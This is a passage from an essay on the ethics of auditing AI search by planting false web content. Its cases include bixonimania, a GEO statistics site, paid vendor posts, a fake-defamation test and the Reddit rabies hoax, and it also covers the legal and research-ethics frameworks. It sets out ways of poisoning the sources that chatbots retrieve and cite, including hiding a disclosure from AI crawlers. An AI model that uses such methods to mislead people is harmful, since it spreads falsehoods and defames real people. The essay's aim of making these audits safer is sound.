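In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot returned an answer calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini's answer gave too much blue light as the cause, and ChatGPT gave users answers about whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of the questions named the condition, but others were about discolored eyelids and blue light. Using an invented name did not protect people who asked about symptoms, because the team had attached the name to real ones. Someone with sore eyes and pink eyelids may have an infection, and could put off treating it after reading that a screen was the cause.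 Smithsonian magazine describes no such case, but anyone who did delay treatment would have had no reason to connect the delay to an experiment in Sweden.

The claim also got into the scientific record. Some researchers cited the preprints, apparently without reading them. One of the citing papers appeared in the medical journal Cureus, which later retracted it. The preprint server has since taken down both fake preprints.

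There is a good case for the experiment because it traced one false claim from a preprint server into chatbots and then into other people's papers, which no private test could have done. The jokes strengthen the result, since anyone who opened the papers would have seen that something was wrong. Alex Ruani, a misinformation researcher at University College London, called the project "a master class on how mis- and disinformation operates".

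The main objection is to the choice of a medical subject. The team could have tested the route through the preprint server with a made-up beetle, described in papers with the same absurd acknowledgments, without putting a false diagnosis in front of people with sore eyes. Chatbots may treat medical claims more carefully than claims about beetles, but the team could have tested that difference in emulation.

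Osmanovic Thunström also says she did not expect the systems to give preprints, which she calls "academia's sort of tabloids", as much weight as they did. She had underestimated how far the claim would spread, and other auditors should expect to do the same.

AI companies can fairly reply that newer models behave differently and that answers from April 2024 are poor evidence about products in use today. This weakens the experiment as a measurement, but it doesn't correct the papers that cited an illness that doesn't exist.

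### Fifty thousand statistics

The largest known case of spillover, the spread of planted content beyond the test, began as an experiment on web crawlers. Metehan Yesilyurt is a researcher at Peec AI, which works in generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing or placing content so that AI systems will cite it. In March 2026 he had an OpenAI model write tens of thousands of pages of statistics on marketing, online shopping and web technology in 200 countries, and nobody checked the figures. Cornelißen (2026), in *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie*, reports about 50,000 pages at a total cost of about $50, including 15,000 articles that Yesilyurt added later.

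Google indexed nearly all of the site within a week, but two search updates soon afterwards made the pages almost invisible in its results. ChatGPT kept using them. *Publish stats, get cited* (Yesilyurt, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had sent the site more than 10,000 visits in seven months and that more than 330 domains linked to it, including those of Shopify and DHL. The invented numbers had reached an academic paper and a bank's investment research. Cornelißen says that they also reached an Indian business publication and that, by Yesilyurt's own analysis, ChatGPT did the most to spread them.

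Many more people saw the figures than visited the site. In one 30-day period, Cloudflare's data showed about 72,000 requests from ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages while ChatGPT answers a question. If the 10,000 visits were spread evenly over the seven months, there were about 1,400 a month, or one for every 50 requests. ChatGPT may fetch several pages for one answer and use none of them, but even at five pages per answer, about ten answers drew on the site's pages for each visit.

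Readers who did visit the site could at least learn that it was an experiment, because a notice on the homepage explained that AI had written it. But Yesilyurt (2026) says in his launch-week post, *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10*, that he deliberately hid the notice from AI crawlers, in case OpenAI's crawler used it "to discount the content". The AI systems therefore passed on the site's numbers without seeing the notice, and only the minority of readers who clicked through and looked at the homepage could see it.

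He did warn others not to copy him, and he predicted that Google would drop the site within months. He was right about Google, but an auditor can't rely on a planted page disappearing, because one company's filters don't protect another company's users. The experiment was never in a sandbox, since the website was public and invited every crawler. His French account of October 2026 is nonetheless titled *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* ("My GEO experiment escaped from the sandbox").

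The Peec AI account introduces the site as part of the company's search for "new tactics". A real correction would require writing to the owners of more than 330 domains, the researchers who wrote the academic paper and the bank, and then to anyone who had relied on their material. It would still miss people who took a figure from ChatGPT and put it in a presentation, because nobody has a list of them.

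### A careful reader

A fictional website fooled a reporter at the investigative newsroom ProPublica for a while, even though he was about as careful as anyone could ask. His case complicates the lesson that Jonathan Goodman and Mariam Rashid, two social scientists at Cambridge, took from bixonimania, which was that "it's up to us" not to be manipulated by AI tools.

In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), Elliott describes finishing an investigation of a Texas oil refinery startup. He and his colleagues had spent weeks going through lawsuits, property records and company filings on its chief executive, and had concluded that the man was struggling to fund a single project. Shortly before publication, they looked up Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, another company the chief executive had registered. Its website claimed more than 850 employees and storage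 for 28 million barrels of oil at six hubs around the world.

Elliott briefly panicked that he had missed a major business. He searched for the company's supposed top executives, Sarah Jenkins and David Chen, and found no trace of either, but wondered whether their names were too common. The company was real, so checking the business registry would have confirmed that it existed. The phone numbers listed for it online belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and an OB-GYN office. He calls what happened an "AI-fueled feedback loop" between a fictional website and a search engine that pushes unreliable answers.

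The harm is the same whoever built the site and whatever their reason. A careful reader who doubts a claim looks for a second source, and may mistake an AI answer written from the first source for independent confirmation. The website harmed Elliott whether or not he believed it, because it made him doubt correct reporting and took up his time just before a deadline. Most people who ask an AI product about a company don't have weeks of records or colleagues to help them check the answer.

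His trouble with the executives' names is a good reason for auditors to choose unusual ones. Searching for a common name like "Sarah Jenkins" doesn't show whether the executive exists, but searching for a unique name quickly shows that only one page mentions her.

### Why labels fail

Stating on the page that its claim is false is the obvious safeguard, but readers of the AI's answer may not see that warning. A search system may give the model only an extract that doesn't include it. A model that does receive the warning may still omit it, because the user asked only what causes pink eyelids and not about the status of a preprint. A person may then copy the claim from the answer without the warning. If each of these three steps kept the warning 70% of the time (an invented figure), it would survive all three in about a third of cases.

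A label also changes what the auditor is testing. A system that repeats a claim the page itself calls false has failed badly, as the chatbots did with bixonimania. But if it doesn't repeat the claim, it may only be responding to the label, so the auditor still doesn't know how it would treat an ordinary false page. This is presumably why the Abu Dhabi team's instructions for writing its pages ruled out disclaimers and any mention that the articles were fictional. Most of the pages had a paragraph on safety or limitations, but it dealt with the supposed subject and didn't warn readers that the article was fictional. The instructions also asked for links to real government agencies and universities, which made it look as if those institutions supported the claims.

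With no label on the page, readers depended on the AI systems for a warning, which most answers didn't give.

Labels are more useful once the auditor has collected the last answer. The auditor can then replace the page, at the same address, with a short statement that the claim was false and part of a test. Anyone who follows a link from an old answer will find an explanation instead of an error message, and a system that fetches the page again will get the correction. This keeps the invented name on the web, which seems acceptable if the claim has already spread. If nobody outside the audit has seen the claim, deletion is probably better. The warning should be in the same sentence as the name ("the fictional Cactus Gravity Protocol"), so that an extract can't easily separate them.

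### Safeguards at Abu Dhabi and Fudan

Both of the large university studies describe their precautions in some detail.

| | Abu Dhabi | Fudan |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded subjects | No whole field, but no usable medical advice, and no living people in political or legal topics | Health, finance, politics, public safety, and anything aimed at vulnerable people |
| Invented entities | Yes, with names checked against real ones | Yes, but some articles concerned real subjects and places |
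| Where the content appeared | The researchers' own sites, without promotion | Public platforms with their own readers |
| Disclaimers | None on the planted pages | Added during clean-up to posts the team could still edit |
| Removal | Sites taken offline at the end | Posts deleted within four weeks of the end of each phase, with a log |
| Watching for spread | Not mentioned among the safeguards | During and after the study |
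| Asking again after removal | Not mentioned among the safeguards | All ten AI systems |

The Fudan study has the better clean-up plan. Liu and colleagues recorded when they deleted each post and whether any copy remained, and they say they looked for reposts and articles based on their material and intervened when necessary. They don't say how often they intervened, which would have helped other auditors estimate the risk of spillover. They also had much more to clean up, with at least 178 posts across their experiments compared with 56 pages in the Abu Dhabi study. The posts were on platforms such as Zhihu and YouTube, where people could find them without using AI search.

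In the Abu Dhabi study, Guerra and colleagues contained their planted claims better at the start. They did not promote their pages and wrote them so that general searches were unlikely to return them. They also switched off the ChatGPT setting that lets OpenAI train on conversations, so that their own questions wouldn't feed the claims into a later model. A crawler may still pick up the planted texts from the archive where the team shares them with other researchers, though they now appear with an explanation.

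The two teams differ most clearly in the subjects they excluded, and neither kept entirely to the spirit of its own rules. Guerra and colleagues excluded an invented medical regimen because it could hurt somebody. But they kept a hair tool that supposedly cures headaches (which appeared in eight of nine answers about it), a rapid gut treatment called "Microbiome Boost Therapy" (five of nine) and a drug that supposedly reverses aging (three of nine). Readers can't buy products that don't exist, which limits the damage. The gut treatment is more worrying because an interested reader could easily find a clinic selling something similar.

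One of their political pages presented audits of election technology as a cover for hidden vote manipulation. This resembles stories that already circulate, which the team had meant to avoid reinforcing. The page never appeared in an answer, but this was because it was on one of the least visible sites, not because the team had chosen a safe subject.

Liu and colleagues say that their travel articles avoided safety claims. But one article on a real destination listed camping beside a lake of magma among its attractions, and another advertised free access to an airport runway at sunset. The team did not vouch for these details, but a traveler reading them would not have known that.

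A list of excluded subjects can also miss a claim because it seems dull. For their topic on junior programmers, Liu and colleagues credited an invented research firm with the finding that AI tools now complete 91.3% of the tasks once given to junior developers. Reading that figure hurts nobody, but a student choosing a degree might remember it and a journalist might reuse it. Yesilyurt's site shows that such figures spread easily.

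### Thirteen posts for $14

Clean-up plans also assume that the auditor controls the pages. Liu and colleagues gave up that control when they hired a GEO vendor, to see whether a customer could buy a place in an AI answer.

The team posed as researchers who wanted more attention for a recent publication, and gave the vendor material about an invented imaging technique called PedoSAT photoacoustic cryo-microtomography. They bought the cheapest option, for $14. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms, from accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, the team found that the AI system Doubao was citing one of the posts and repeating its markers.

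The purchase connected a payment to a particular AI answer, evidence that would have been hard to get any other way. But the posts belonged to the vendor's accounts, so the researchers could not delete them. They asked the vendor and the platforms to remove them, and recorded which pages stayed reachable. They don't report how many of the 13 came down.

The researchers defend the topic as harmless because it involved no real product, person or institution and made no health claim. That is mostly fair, but other scientists might cite a made-up scientific method, as some did with bixonimania. The falsehood was also unnecessary, since planting a true but trivial fact would have tested just as well whether a payment leads to a citation. If the vendor had left such posts up, the web would have gained 13 accurate pages. Anyone who publishes through an account they don't control should treat the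 content as permanent and make it true.

### Estimating the harm before publishing

An auditor can compare designs with a rough estimate of the expected harm from a planted claim:

expected harm = *r* × *T* × *b* × *c*

Here *r* is the number of outsiders who receive the claim each day, *T* is the number of days it circulates, *b* is the share of recipients who believe it, and *c* is the average harm per believer. That average includes the many believers who don't act on the claim and aren't harmed.

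The table gives three examples. The reach in the last column is based on the 72,000 monthly requests for Yesilyurt's pages and generously assumes that each request came from a different person. All the other inputs are invented.

| | A prize for an invented board game | An invented cause for real symptoms | Invented market statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached per day | 1 | 5 | 2,400 |
| Days | 30 | 30 | 30 |
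| Share who believe it | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Average cost per believer | 1 minute | 1 in 30 delays treatment | 10 minutes |
| Expected harm | 15 minutes | 1 person delays treatment | 1,200 hours |

The auditor has the most control over how much harm believing the claim could do, because that depends mainly on the subject. The auditor also has some control over how many people see the claim, through the choice of host, the number of pages and whether the topic overlaps with questions people already ask. The auditor has little influence over whether readers believe it, since that depends on how confidently the AI system words its answer. The auditor can control how long the claim stays up only on the original page. Some systems in the Fudan study still cited articles days after the team had deleted them.

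Once other people repeat the claim, the auditor cannot control how many more people see it or how much longer it stays online. Choosing a harmless subject is the only safeguard that still works after the claim has spread, because nobody loses much by believing that a board game won a prize.

A false claim can do more harm when it is reused elsewhere. A false figure about marketing budgets does little damage in a blog post but could do a lot in a bank's investment research. The auditor should therefore base the estimate of harm on the most serious plausible use, not on what a typical reader would do.

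The formula is less suited to rare but severe outcomes. An expected harm of one delayed treatment may mean a week of itching or a permanent loss of sight, and nobody can estimate the inputs well enough to tell which is more likely. For health, emergencies and elections, it makes more sense to rule the subject out, as Fudan's list does, than to go ahead because the estimated harm is small. The estimate also leaves out people like Elliott, who lost time on the claim without ever quite believing it.

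Reach is the only input an auditor can watch during the test. If ChatGPT's fetcher requests the page far more often than the audit's own questions can explain, outsiders are probably asking too. These counts need checking because any program can call itself ChatGPT-User. Search Engine Journal recommends comparing each request's IP address with those the major operators publish for their bots, as Yesilyurt did on his own dashboard.

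Low traffic at the start is also a poor guide to later traffic. His logs from a three-hour sample soon after the launch contain a single ChatGPT-User request, but seven months later the monthly count was about 72,000. An auditor should monitor the page for as long as it is up, and should decide before publishing how much outside interest would be reason to end the test early.

Ending the audit early may not remove every copy of the planted claim. GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for gathering training text, made more than 29,000 requests to Yesilyurt's site in the first 12 hours. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any of those pages went into a model, and no site owner can take them back. The safest assumption about *T* is that some copy of the claim will outlast the audit.

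## Planting falsehoods about real people

A false page about a real person can waste readers' time, as one about a board game can, but it can also lead to that person losing a job, perhaps long after the audit is over. The risk depends largely on whose name the auditor uses, which can range from the auditor's own to that of a stranger who knows nothing about the test.

### The auditor and consenting colleagues

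In his hot-dog ranking, Germain used his own name and those of real reporters who had agreed to appear. Naming oneself is the mildest case because the person who bears the consequences also made the decision, and can tell anyone who asks that the claim is false. The other reporters' consent is a little weaker because they could agree to the wording on the page, but nobody could tell them what AI systems would generate from it or how widely the claim would spread.

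The reporters also consented only for themselves. A reader who asks Google about one of them and gets a made-up ranking has not consented, and neither has another person with the same name.

Consent is harder to withdraw than to give, because a false claim can outlast the page it was planted on. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. An auditor can delete a page quickly, but Doubao was still citing the Fudan team's articles four days after the team deleted them, and press coverage of Germain's trick will probably outlast his page. A volunteer who is happy to be called a hot-dog champion now may regret it two years later, when a recruiter asks a chatbot about them. The auditor should show volunteers the exact text, tell them how long it will stay up and warn them that copies may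 survive. It is also better not to ask one's own students or staff, who may not feel free to refuse.

### Invented people and their namesakes

Inventing a person avoids the problem of consent only if no real person has the same name. Germain's second page described a hula-hooping Miami police officer named Maria Rodriguez, known as "The Spinner". The nickname was a good marker, but the name was too common. About 1.1 million people in the 2010 US census had the surname Rodriguez. If one in a hundred of them were called Maria, there would be about 11,000 Maria Rodriguezes, and the Miami police could easily employ one.

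An answer that mentions Officer Maria Rodriguez might therefore come from a news report about a real officer, which would make the count inaccurate. Worse, an answer about the real officer might include the hula hoops.

An unusual name makes counting easier, but it can do more harm to anyone who has it. If only one person has the name, readers will assume a story is about that person, which they couldn't do if 11,000 people shared it. This risk is relevant to *Negative GEO experiment*, in which Sissons describes how Reboot Online, a marketing agency that sells GEO services, tried to get AI systems to repeat damaging claims about a man called Fred Brazeal. The agency invented him, taking his name from a website called Fake Name Generator and using an AI-generated portrait.

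Reboot first asked several AI models about Brazeal and searched for him on Google, and found nothing of substance. It then published false profiles of him on a few established third-party sites. The profiles accused him of manipulative marketing and mentioned legal action and a whistleblower. A tracking tool asked 11 models the same questions several times a day.

After several weeks, two of the 11 models, Perplexity and ChatGPT, were citing the pages. Perplexity included the allegations in its description of Brazeal, with mild hedges such as "is reported as". ChatGPT also mentioned them but questioned the sources and noted that no mainstream outlet supported them. The other nine never mentioned Brazeal.

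The contrast between Perplexity and ChatGPT is useful because both found the pages but handled them differently. The silence of the other nine is much harder to interpret, since Sissons doesn't show that they had access to the pages. He also doesn't report the number of answers, and the test involved only one invented man. The test supports his conclusion that some systems can repeat unsupported accusations, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

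Reboot's search for Brazeal was a sound baseline check, but it couldn't show that nobody has the name. A real Fred Brazeal with no web presence would be harmed most, because the planted profiles would be all that anyone found about him. The agency says that it removes test content when an experiment ends and asks readers to report any that remains. That is worth doing, but it would have been safer to choose a name that no real person would have and accusations more absurd than fraud.

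Even a unique name doesn't give complete protection, because AI systems confuse similar names. Perplexity, for example, mistook the paperweight maker Xarumei for the phone maker Xiaomi.

### Public figures

In June 2026 an AI search feature displayed a claim that the president of the United States had died of rabies. The claim came from r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members invent absurd stories and discuss them as if they were true, so that AI systems will repeat them. The forum started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026).

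The members' favorite story was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (Antipov, 2026) describes how they posted messages of mourning and fake screenshots, and commenters played along. One post, which Gray quotes, added that Vance had infected Donald Trump and that Trump had died on June 7. It said Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had told Trump that a bite from Vance would give him superpowers. The post gave Vance's age as 205 and named Kennedy's source as an article he had written in red crayon as a teenager.

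A website posing as WKNA 49, a local broadcaster in West Virginia, then ran the story. The site appears to run largely on AI, according to Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that DuckDuckGo's Search Assist cited the site's article and an ABC News report when it told users that Trump and Vance were dead. The site had copied the hoax from Reddit, and the ABC News report was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies and didn't mention Trump.

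The screenshot that circulated shows the question "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes that he did. Gray reports that users got the false answer when they asked whether the president was dead. That would be much more serious, because many people ask that question without having heard of the hoax. PolitiFact found that during an earlier rumor, in August 2025, one post on X claiming that Trump was dead got 13.8 million views, and Google searches for "is Trump dead" began rising the same day. An auditor who plants a claim about a president can't assume that nobody will search for it.

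DuckDuckGo said that its feature had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the answer and promised updates. Brave, whose AI search had also reported Vance's death, replied that search engines, with or without AI, can't be oracles of truth and that users should check the sources. Brave is right that no search engine can guarantee its results, but DuckDuckGo users would have found it hard to spot the falsehood by checking the sources, because these appeared to be a local broadcaster and a national news network.

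It is also unclear which company's model made the error. DuckDuckGo uses other companies' models, and *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) lists Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the suppliers. Forum members complained that various AI models still said Vance was alive, so other products evidently did not repeat the story. Nobody asked the same question repeatedly and counted the answers, so the error rate is unknown.

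The hoax was not an audit, but an auditor who planted the same story with good intentions would have caused the same harm. Reddit told Gray that its rules ban AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real individuals. Taken literally, this rule would not cover a hoax written by hand.

Guerra and colleagues in Abu Dhabi tied their invented news to harmless events, such as trade shows, in all but one of their 56 topics. The exception, which they acknowledge, was a page that connected the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein to a nonsensical claim about an acrylic-nails company. They wanted to check anecdotally whether heavy news coverage would keep a planted page out of the answers. The page appeared in one of nine answers (11.1%), compared with a rate of 31% overall. Even if the nine answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 44%, which includes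 the overall rate, so the test taught them very little. The risk was limited because the claim was nonsensical, but the Epstein case has living victims, and many people search for the names of those who appear in the files. Another heavily covered story, such as a World Cup final, would have served as well.

### Private people

Naming a private person in a planted falsehood without their consent is the worst case. There is often little or nothing else about them online, so the planted page may be the only result when someone searches their name. They have no press office to rebut the claim, and they may never learn that it was why an employer stopped replying to them.

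AI systems already produce falsehoods about real people without any planted page. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as having murdered two of his sons. The answer also included true details, including his home town and the number of his children. An auditor who planted such a story would add to a risk that the person named in it can neither see nor control.

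### What the law holds against the auditor

In US law, a defamatory statement is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that damages their reputation. The plaintiff must also prove fault. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Courts later extended this rule to other public figures. Private people generally have to prove only negligence.

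Many lawsuits against journalists fail on the knowledge requirement, because a reporter who made a mistake usually believed the story. The requirement gives an auditor almost no protection, because the auditor invented the claim. The list of markers, the baseline check and the registered plan make the audit sound, but they would also be the plaintiff's best evidence that the auditor knew the claim was false.

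But a false statement is defamatory only if it harms someone's reputation. Calling a reporter a hot-dog champion probably does no harm, and US courts have generally held that a false report of someone's death doesn't either. The story that Kennedy gave fatal medical advice would harm his reputation if anyone believed it. The Supreme Court protected a crude parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell in 1988 because no reasonable reader could have taken it as fact. The Reddit post, with its crayon and its 205-year-old vice president, would have a good claim to the same protection. But DuckDuckGo's answer reported the deaths as fact, so its readers could miss the joke. An auditor who adds "this is not satire" to a damaging page, as Germain did to his harmless one, weakens this defense.

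A false statement about a real person can be unlawful even if it makes them look good. The baseball pitcher Warren Spahn sued over a flattering children's biography that invented dialogue and credited him with a military medal he had not won. New York's highest court ruled for him in 1967 under the state's privacy law.

English law is stricter with publishers on fault but sets a higher threshold for harm. A claimant doesn't have to prove that the publisher was careless or knew the statement was false, but under the Defamation Act 2013 must show that the statement has seriously harmed their reputation or is likely to. The act has a defense for people who reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. An auditor might try this defense, but it suits a reporter who believed a story much better than someone who made one up.

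The classic case on namesakes is also English. In 1908 the *Sunday Chronicle* ran a humorous sketch about Artemus Jones, a churchwarden from Peckham who was in France with a woman who was not his wife. A real barrister called Artemus Jones sued. The paper said it had invented its character, but the barrister's friends testified that they had thought the sketch was about him, and in December 1909 the House of Lords upheld damages of £1,750. Since 1996, a publisher who didn't know that a statement referred to a real person has been able to offer a correction, an apology and compensation, which usually ends the dispute. The serious-harm test would also stop many such claims. Still, if an auditor accuses a made-up marketer of fraud and a real marketer has the same name, having invented the character is not, by itself, a defense in England.

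In Germany the same conduct can be a crime. Section 187 of the criminal code covers knowingly false factual claims that could bring a person into contempt or endanger their credit. Making such claims publicly carries up to five years in prison. German civil courts also protect people against some invented statements that aren't insulting. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages of 15,000 marks for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, over an invented magazine interview.

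Data protection law can apply even where defamation law doesn't. The GDPR covers information about any identifiable living person, true or false. Its accuracy principle requires those who process personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors. An auditor who knowingly publishes a false claim about a real person is deliberately creating inaccurate personal data.

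The GDPR has two sets of exceptions that might help an auditor. For scientific research, national law can limit some individual rights, such as the right to have data corrected, but this exception doesn't remove the accuracy principle. For journalism and academic expression, EU countries must make exemptions where these are necessary to reconcile data protection with free expression, and these can cover the accuracy principle. They vary by country, and an auditor would struggle to argue that using a stranger's name was necessary if a volunteer's would have worked.

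### Who is liable for the AI's answer

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in AI Overviews. The plaintiffs were two publishers in the same media group, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026). The overviews had linked them to subscription scams. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google's AI had confused them with other companies.

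For two decades, German courts had held search engine operators liable only after someone notified them of an obvious infringement, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). The Munich court declined to extend this rule to AI Overviews. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that ordinary results list sources and quote them directly, while an overview is new content only loosely based on its sources. The court also rejected Google's argument that people can check the answers themselves. It ordered Google to stop repeating the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

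Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the theory of liability unusual. According to Security Management (2026), the court also found that an AI Overview lacks the free-speech protection a person's opinion might have, because an algorithm produces it. The decision is a preliminary injunction, and Google has said it will appeal.

Nobody had planted a page in the Munich case. Google would have a somewhat better defense if an overview faithfully summarized a planted lie, because the overview would add less of its own. But if the overview counts as Google's own statement, pointing to a bad source may not be enough.

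A Georgia court reached nearly the opposite result in May 2025. The radio host Mark Walters had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT warns users that it can make mistakes and the journalist had not believed the answer. The similar argument about checking failed in Munich. The Georgia court also found no negligence, no knowledge that the statement was false, and no harm to Walters.

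Other US disputes have left the question open. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over claims that its AI had linked him to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. They settled that August, and in October he sued Google over its AI's answers. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, also sued Google in 2025, because an AI Overview had said that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

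In most of these disputes, the plaintiffs blamed the AI for inventing the claim or misreading its sources. A planted claim would put the AI company in a stronger position. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides, but it doesn't protect the person who provides it. Whether the law covers AI summaries is disputed, but the company's argument is strongest when the AI has repeated what a web page said.

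An injured person would therefore have good reason to sue the auditor instead. Under US law, the original publisher of a claim can be liable for the harm caused when others repeat it, if the repetition was reasonably foreseeable. An auditor who published the claim to find out whether ChatGPT would repeat it can hardly argue that the repetition was unforeseeable.

### Whether an audit ever needs a real person's name

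The best reason to name real people is that AI systems may treat them differently from invented ones. A model has often learned something about a real person in training, and a search may find true pages alongside the false one. Developers also add safeguards for some names. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response when it had to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped expose.

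Nobody would have built such a filter for Fred Brazeal, so Reboot's test may overstate how easily a lie about a real person gets through. It may also understate this, because ChatGPT could find no reliable source that mentioned Brazeal. The same accusation might look more credible against a real marketer with a real employer and an old conference talk online.

Results for one kind of real person may not apply to another either. In January 2026, *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) compared searches about "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory from the 1990s, with searches about a newer theory that 15-minute cities are a plan to control residents. Google's overviews seldom mentioned the chemtrails theory, but 12.5% of those on 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. If the same pattern holds for names,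 people who have long been famous will be better protected than people who have only recently become known. This is an analogy, though, and the rabies hoax shows that fame alone doesn't always protect people.

False AI answers also have real victims, and a company that has lost customers to such an answer learns little from a test about a fictional man.

These are good reasons to test real names, but auditors can use the names of people who have agreed to it. An auditor can start with their own, which is enough to show whether a product will repeat a planted claim about a real person with some true pages online. Auditors are often journalists or academics, who tend to have more such pages than most people, so testing volunteers gives a more general result. The auditor could recruit some who are well known and some who are barely online, then plant a trivial false claim about each, such as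 that they own 412 egg cups. The auditor would also plant similar claims about invented people. Comparing how often the product repeats each kind of claim would show how much protection a real name gives.

With 40 names in each group, one answer per name and a rate near 31%, the margin of error on that difference would be about 20 percentage points. A test of this size would detect strong protection for real names but could miss mild protection.

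An auditor who plants only trivial claims can't learn how a system handles accusations, which are the claims that hurt people and probably the ones developers guard against most. With emulation, the auditor can test an accusation against a volunteer by inserting it into the search results without publishing it. But a commercial product may have name filters that the bare model lacks. To test those filters too, the auditor could give the product the unguessable address of a private page that accuses a consenting volunteer. The volunteer would need to know that the AI company will receive the text and may keep a copy.

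Auditors can also study accusations that others have already published. While the rabies hoax was spreading, for example, anyone could have asked ten products neutral and loaded questions about it without adding to the story.

The one thing the volunteer and private tests don't measure is how often a commercial product would find and repeat a serious accusation on the open web against someone who never agreed to the test. An auditor can estimate this by combining the two sets of results, much as with the board game, though the estimate could be off if search engines rank accusations differently from remarks about egg cups. It is hard to think of a case where avoiding that error would matter enough to justify falsely accusing a stranger.

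## Disclosure, authorization and ethics review

Even if the planted claim is harmless and names no strangers, an auditor has to decide whose permission to ask beforehand and whom to tell afterwards. Computer security researchers face the same questions when they probe other people's systems, and after some bad experiences they have worked out fairly detailed answers.

### Four principles and the people they protect

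The standard reference is *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded. It takes three principles from the older Belmont Report and adds a fourth for research on computers and networks.

Respect for persons means that people decide for themselves whether to take part in research, normally by giving informed consent. It also covers people whom the researcher isn't studying but whom the work affects. Readers of a planted page can't consent, because nobody knows who they will be. US research rules let an ethics board waive consent if

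- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare;
- researchers couldn't practicably do the work without it;
- people get more information afterwards, where appropriate.

A page about a prize for an invented board game could probably meet all four conditions if the auditor later replaced it with an explanation. The bixonimania papers would not have met the condition on risk.

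Beneficence means keeping probable harm low and weighing it against the benefit to society. The benefit to the auditor, usually a story, a publication or new clients, doesn't count. Under *The Menlo Report*, review boards should also compare the risk with the risks people meet in ordinary computer use. This comparison slightly favors the auditor, since one more page making a trivial false claim adds almost nothing to the falsehoods already online, but it doesn't justify the test if a safer method would have answered the question.

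Justice means sharing the burdens of research fairly and not picking a group because it is convenient. Auditors will find many data voids in languages with few web pages, but speakers of those languages also have fewer places to check a claim. Planting pages in such a language just because it is easy would be unfair to those readers, though doing so to find out whether AI search serves them badly is easier to defend.

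Respect for law and public interest covers legal due diligence, openness about methods and results, and accountability. Germain was open about his test, publishing an account of the trick under his own name. Yesilyurt was less open because he hid the notice on his statistics site from AI crawlers.

Before applying the principles, the researcher lists everyone the work could affect. This list is probably longer for a planted page than most auditors expect.

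| Who | What they could lose | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Staff time, users' trust | Report the findings before publishing them |
| Search provider behind the product | Quality of its index | Send it the same report |
| Host platform and its moderators | Time, reputation | Use a site of one's own, or ask first |
| Readers | Time, money or health, depending on the claim | Choose a harmless subject and correct the page afterwards |
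| People named on the page | Reputation, privacy | Get their consent or leave them out |
| People who repeat the claim | Credibility | Write to them individually |

Of these parties, only the AI company is being tested. The argument for not warning it in advance is the same one social scientists make for not warning the employers they test, and it doesn't apply to a forum moderator.

### The Linux patches

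In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tested whether Linux kernel developers could be tricked into accepting dangerous code. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. They submitted small patches that each appeared to fix a minor problem but could also open a security hole. They used false names and told nobody in the Linux community.

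The researchers sent five patches, according to IEEE S&P (2021), a statement by the program committee of a leading security conference that had accepted their paper. One belonged to another project and was sent by accident. Another was a valid fix, which the developers accepted. The other three contained flaws, and the developers accepted none of them, though not necessarily because of the flaws. The committee eventually concluded that the paper's account of the patches was ambiguous and in places misleading, and that the experiment didn't support its main claims.

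The ethical problem had been easy to miss. The paper's review scores put it in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member briefly raised a possible ethical concern, and nobody followed it up. Then, in November 2020, the researchers posted the abstract on Twitter, and people objected. Linderud, Torres-Arias and colleagues, four security specialists, wrote to the conference asking it to reconsider. One of their worries was that automated tools might copy a flawed patch into other versions of Linux without also copying the later correction. (Planted web pages spread in much the same way.)

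Months after the experiment, the conference chairs asked the researchers to consult their university's ethics board. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper. The conference committee later found that the researchers had given the board too little detail, and said it had been a mistake to request the review after the experiment.

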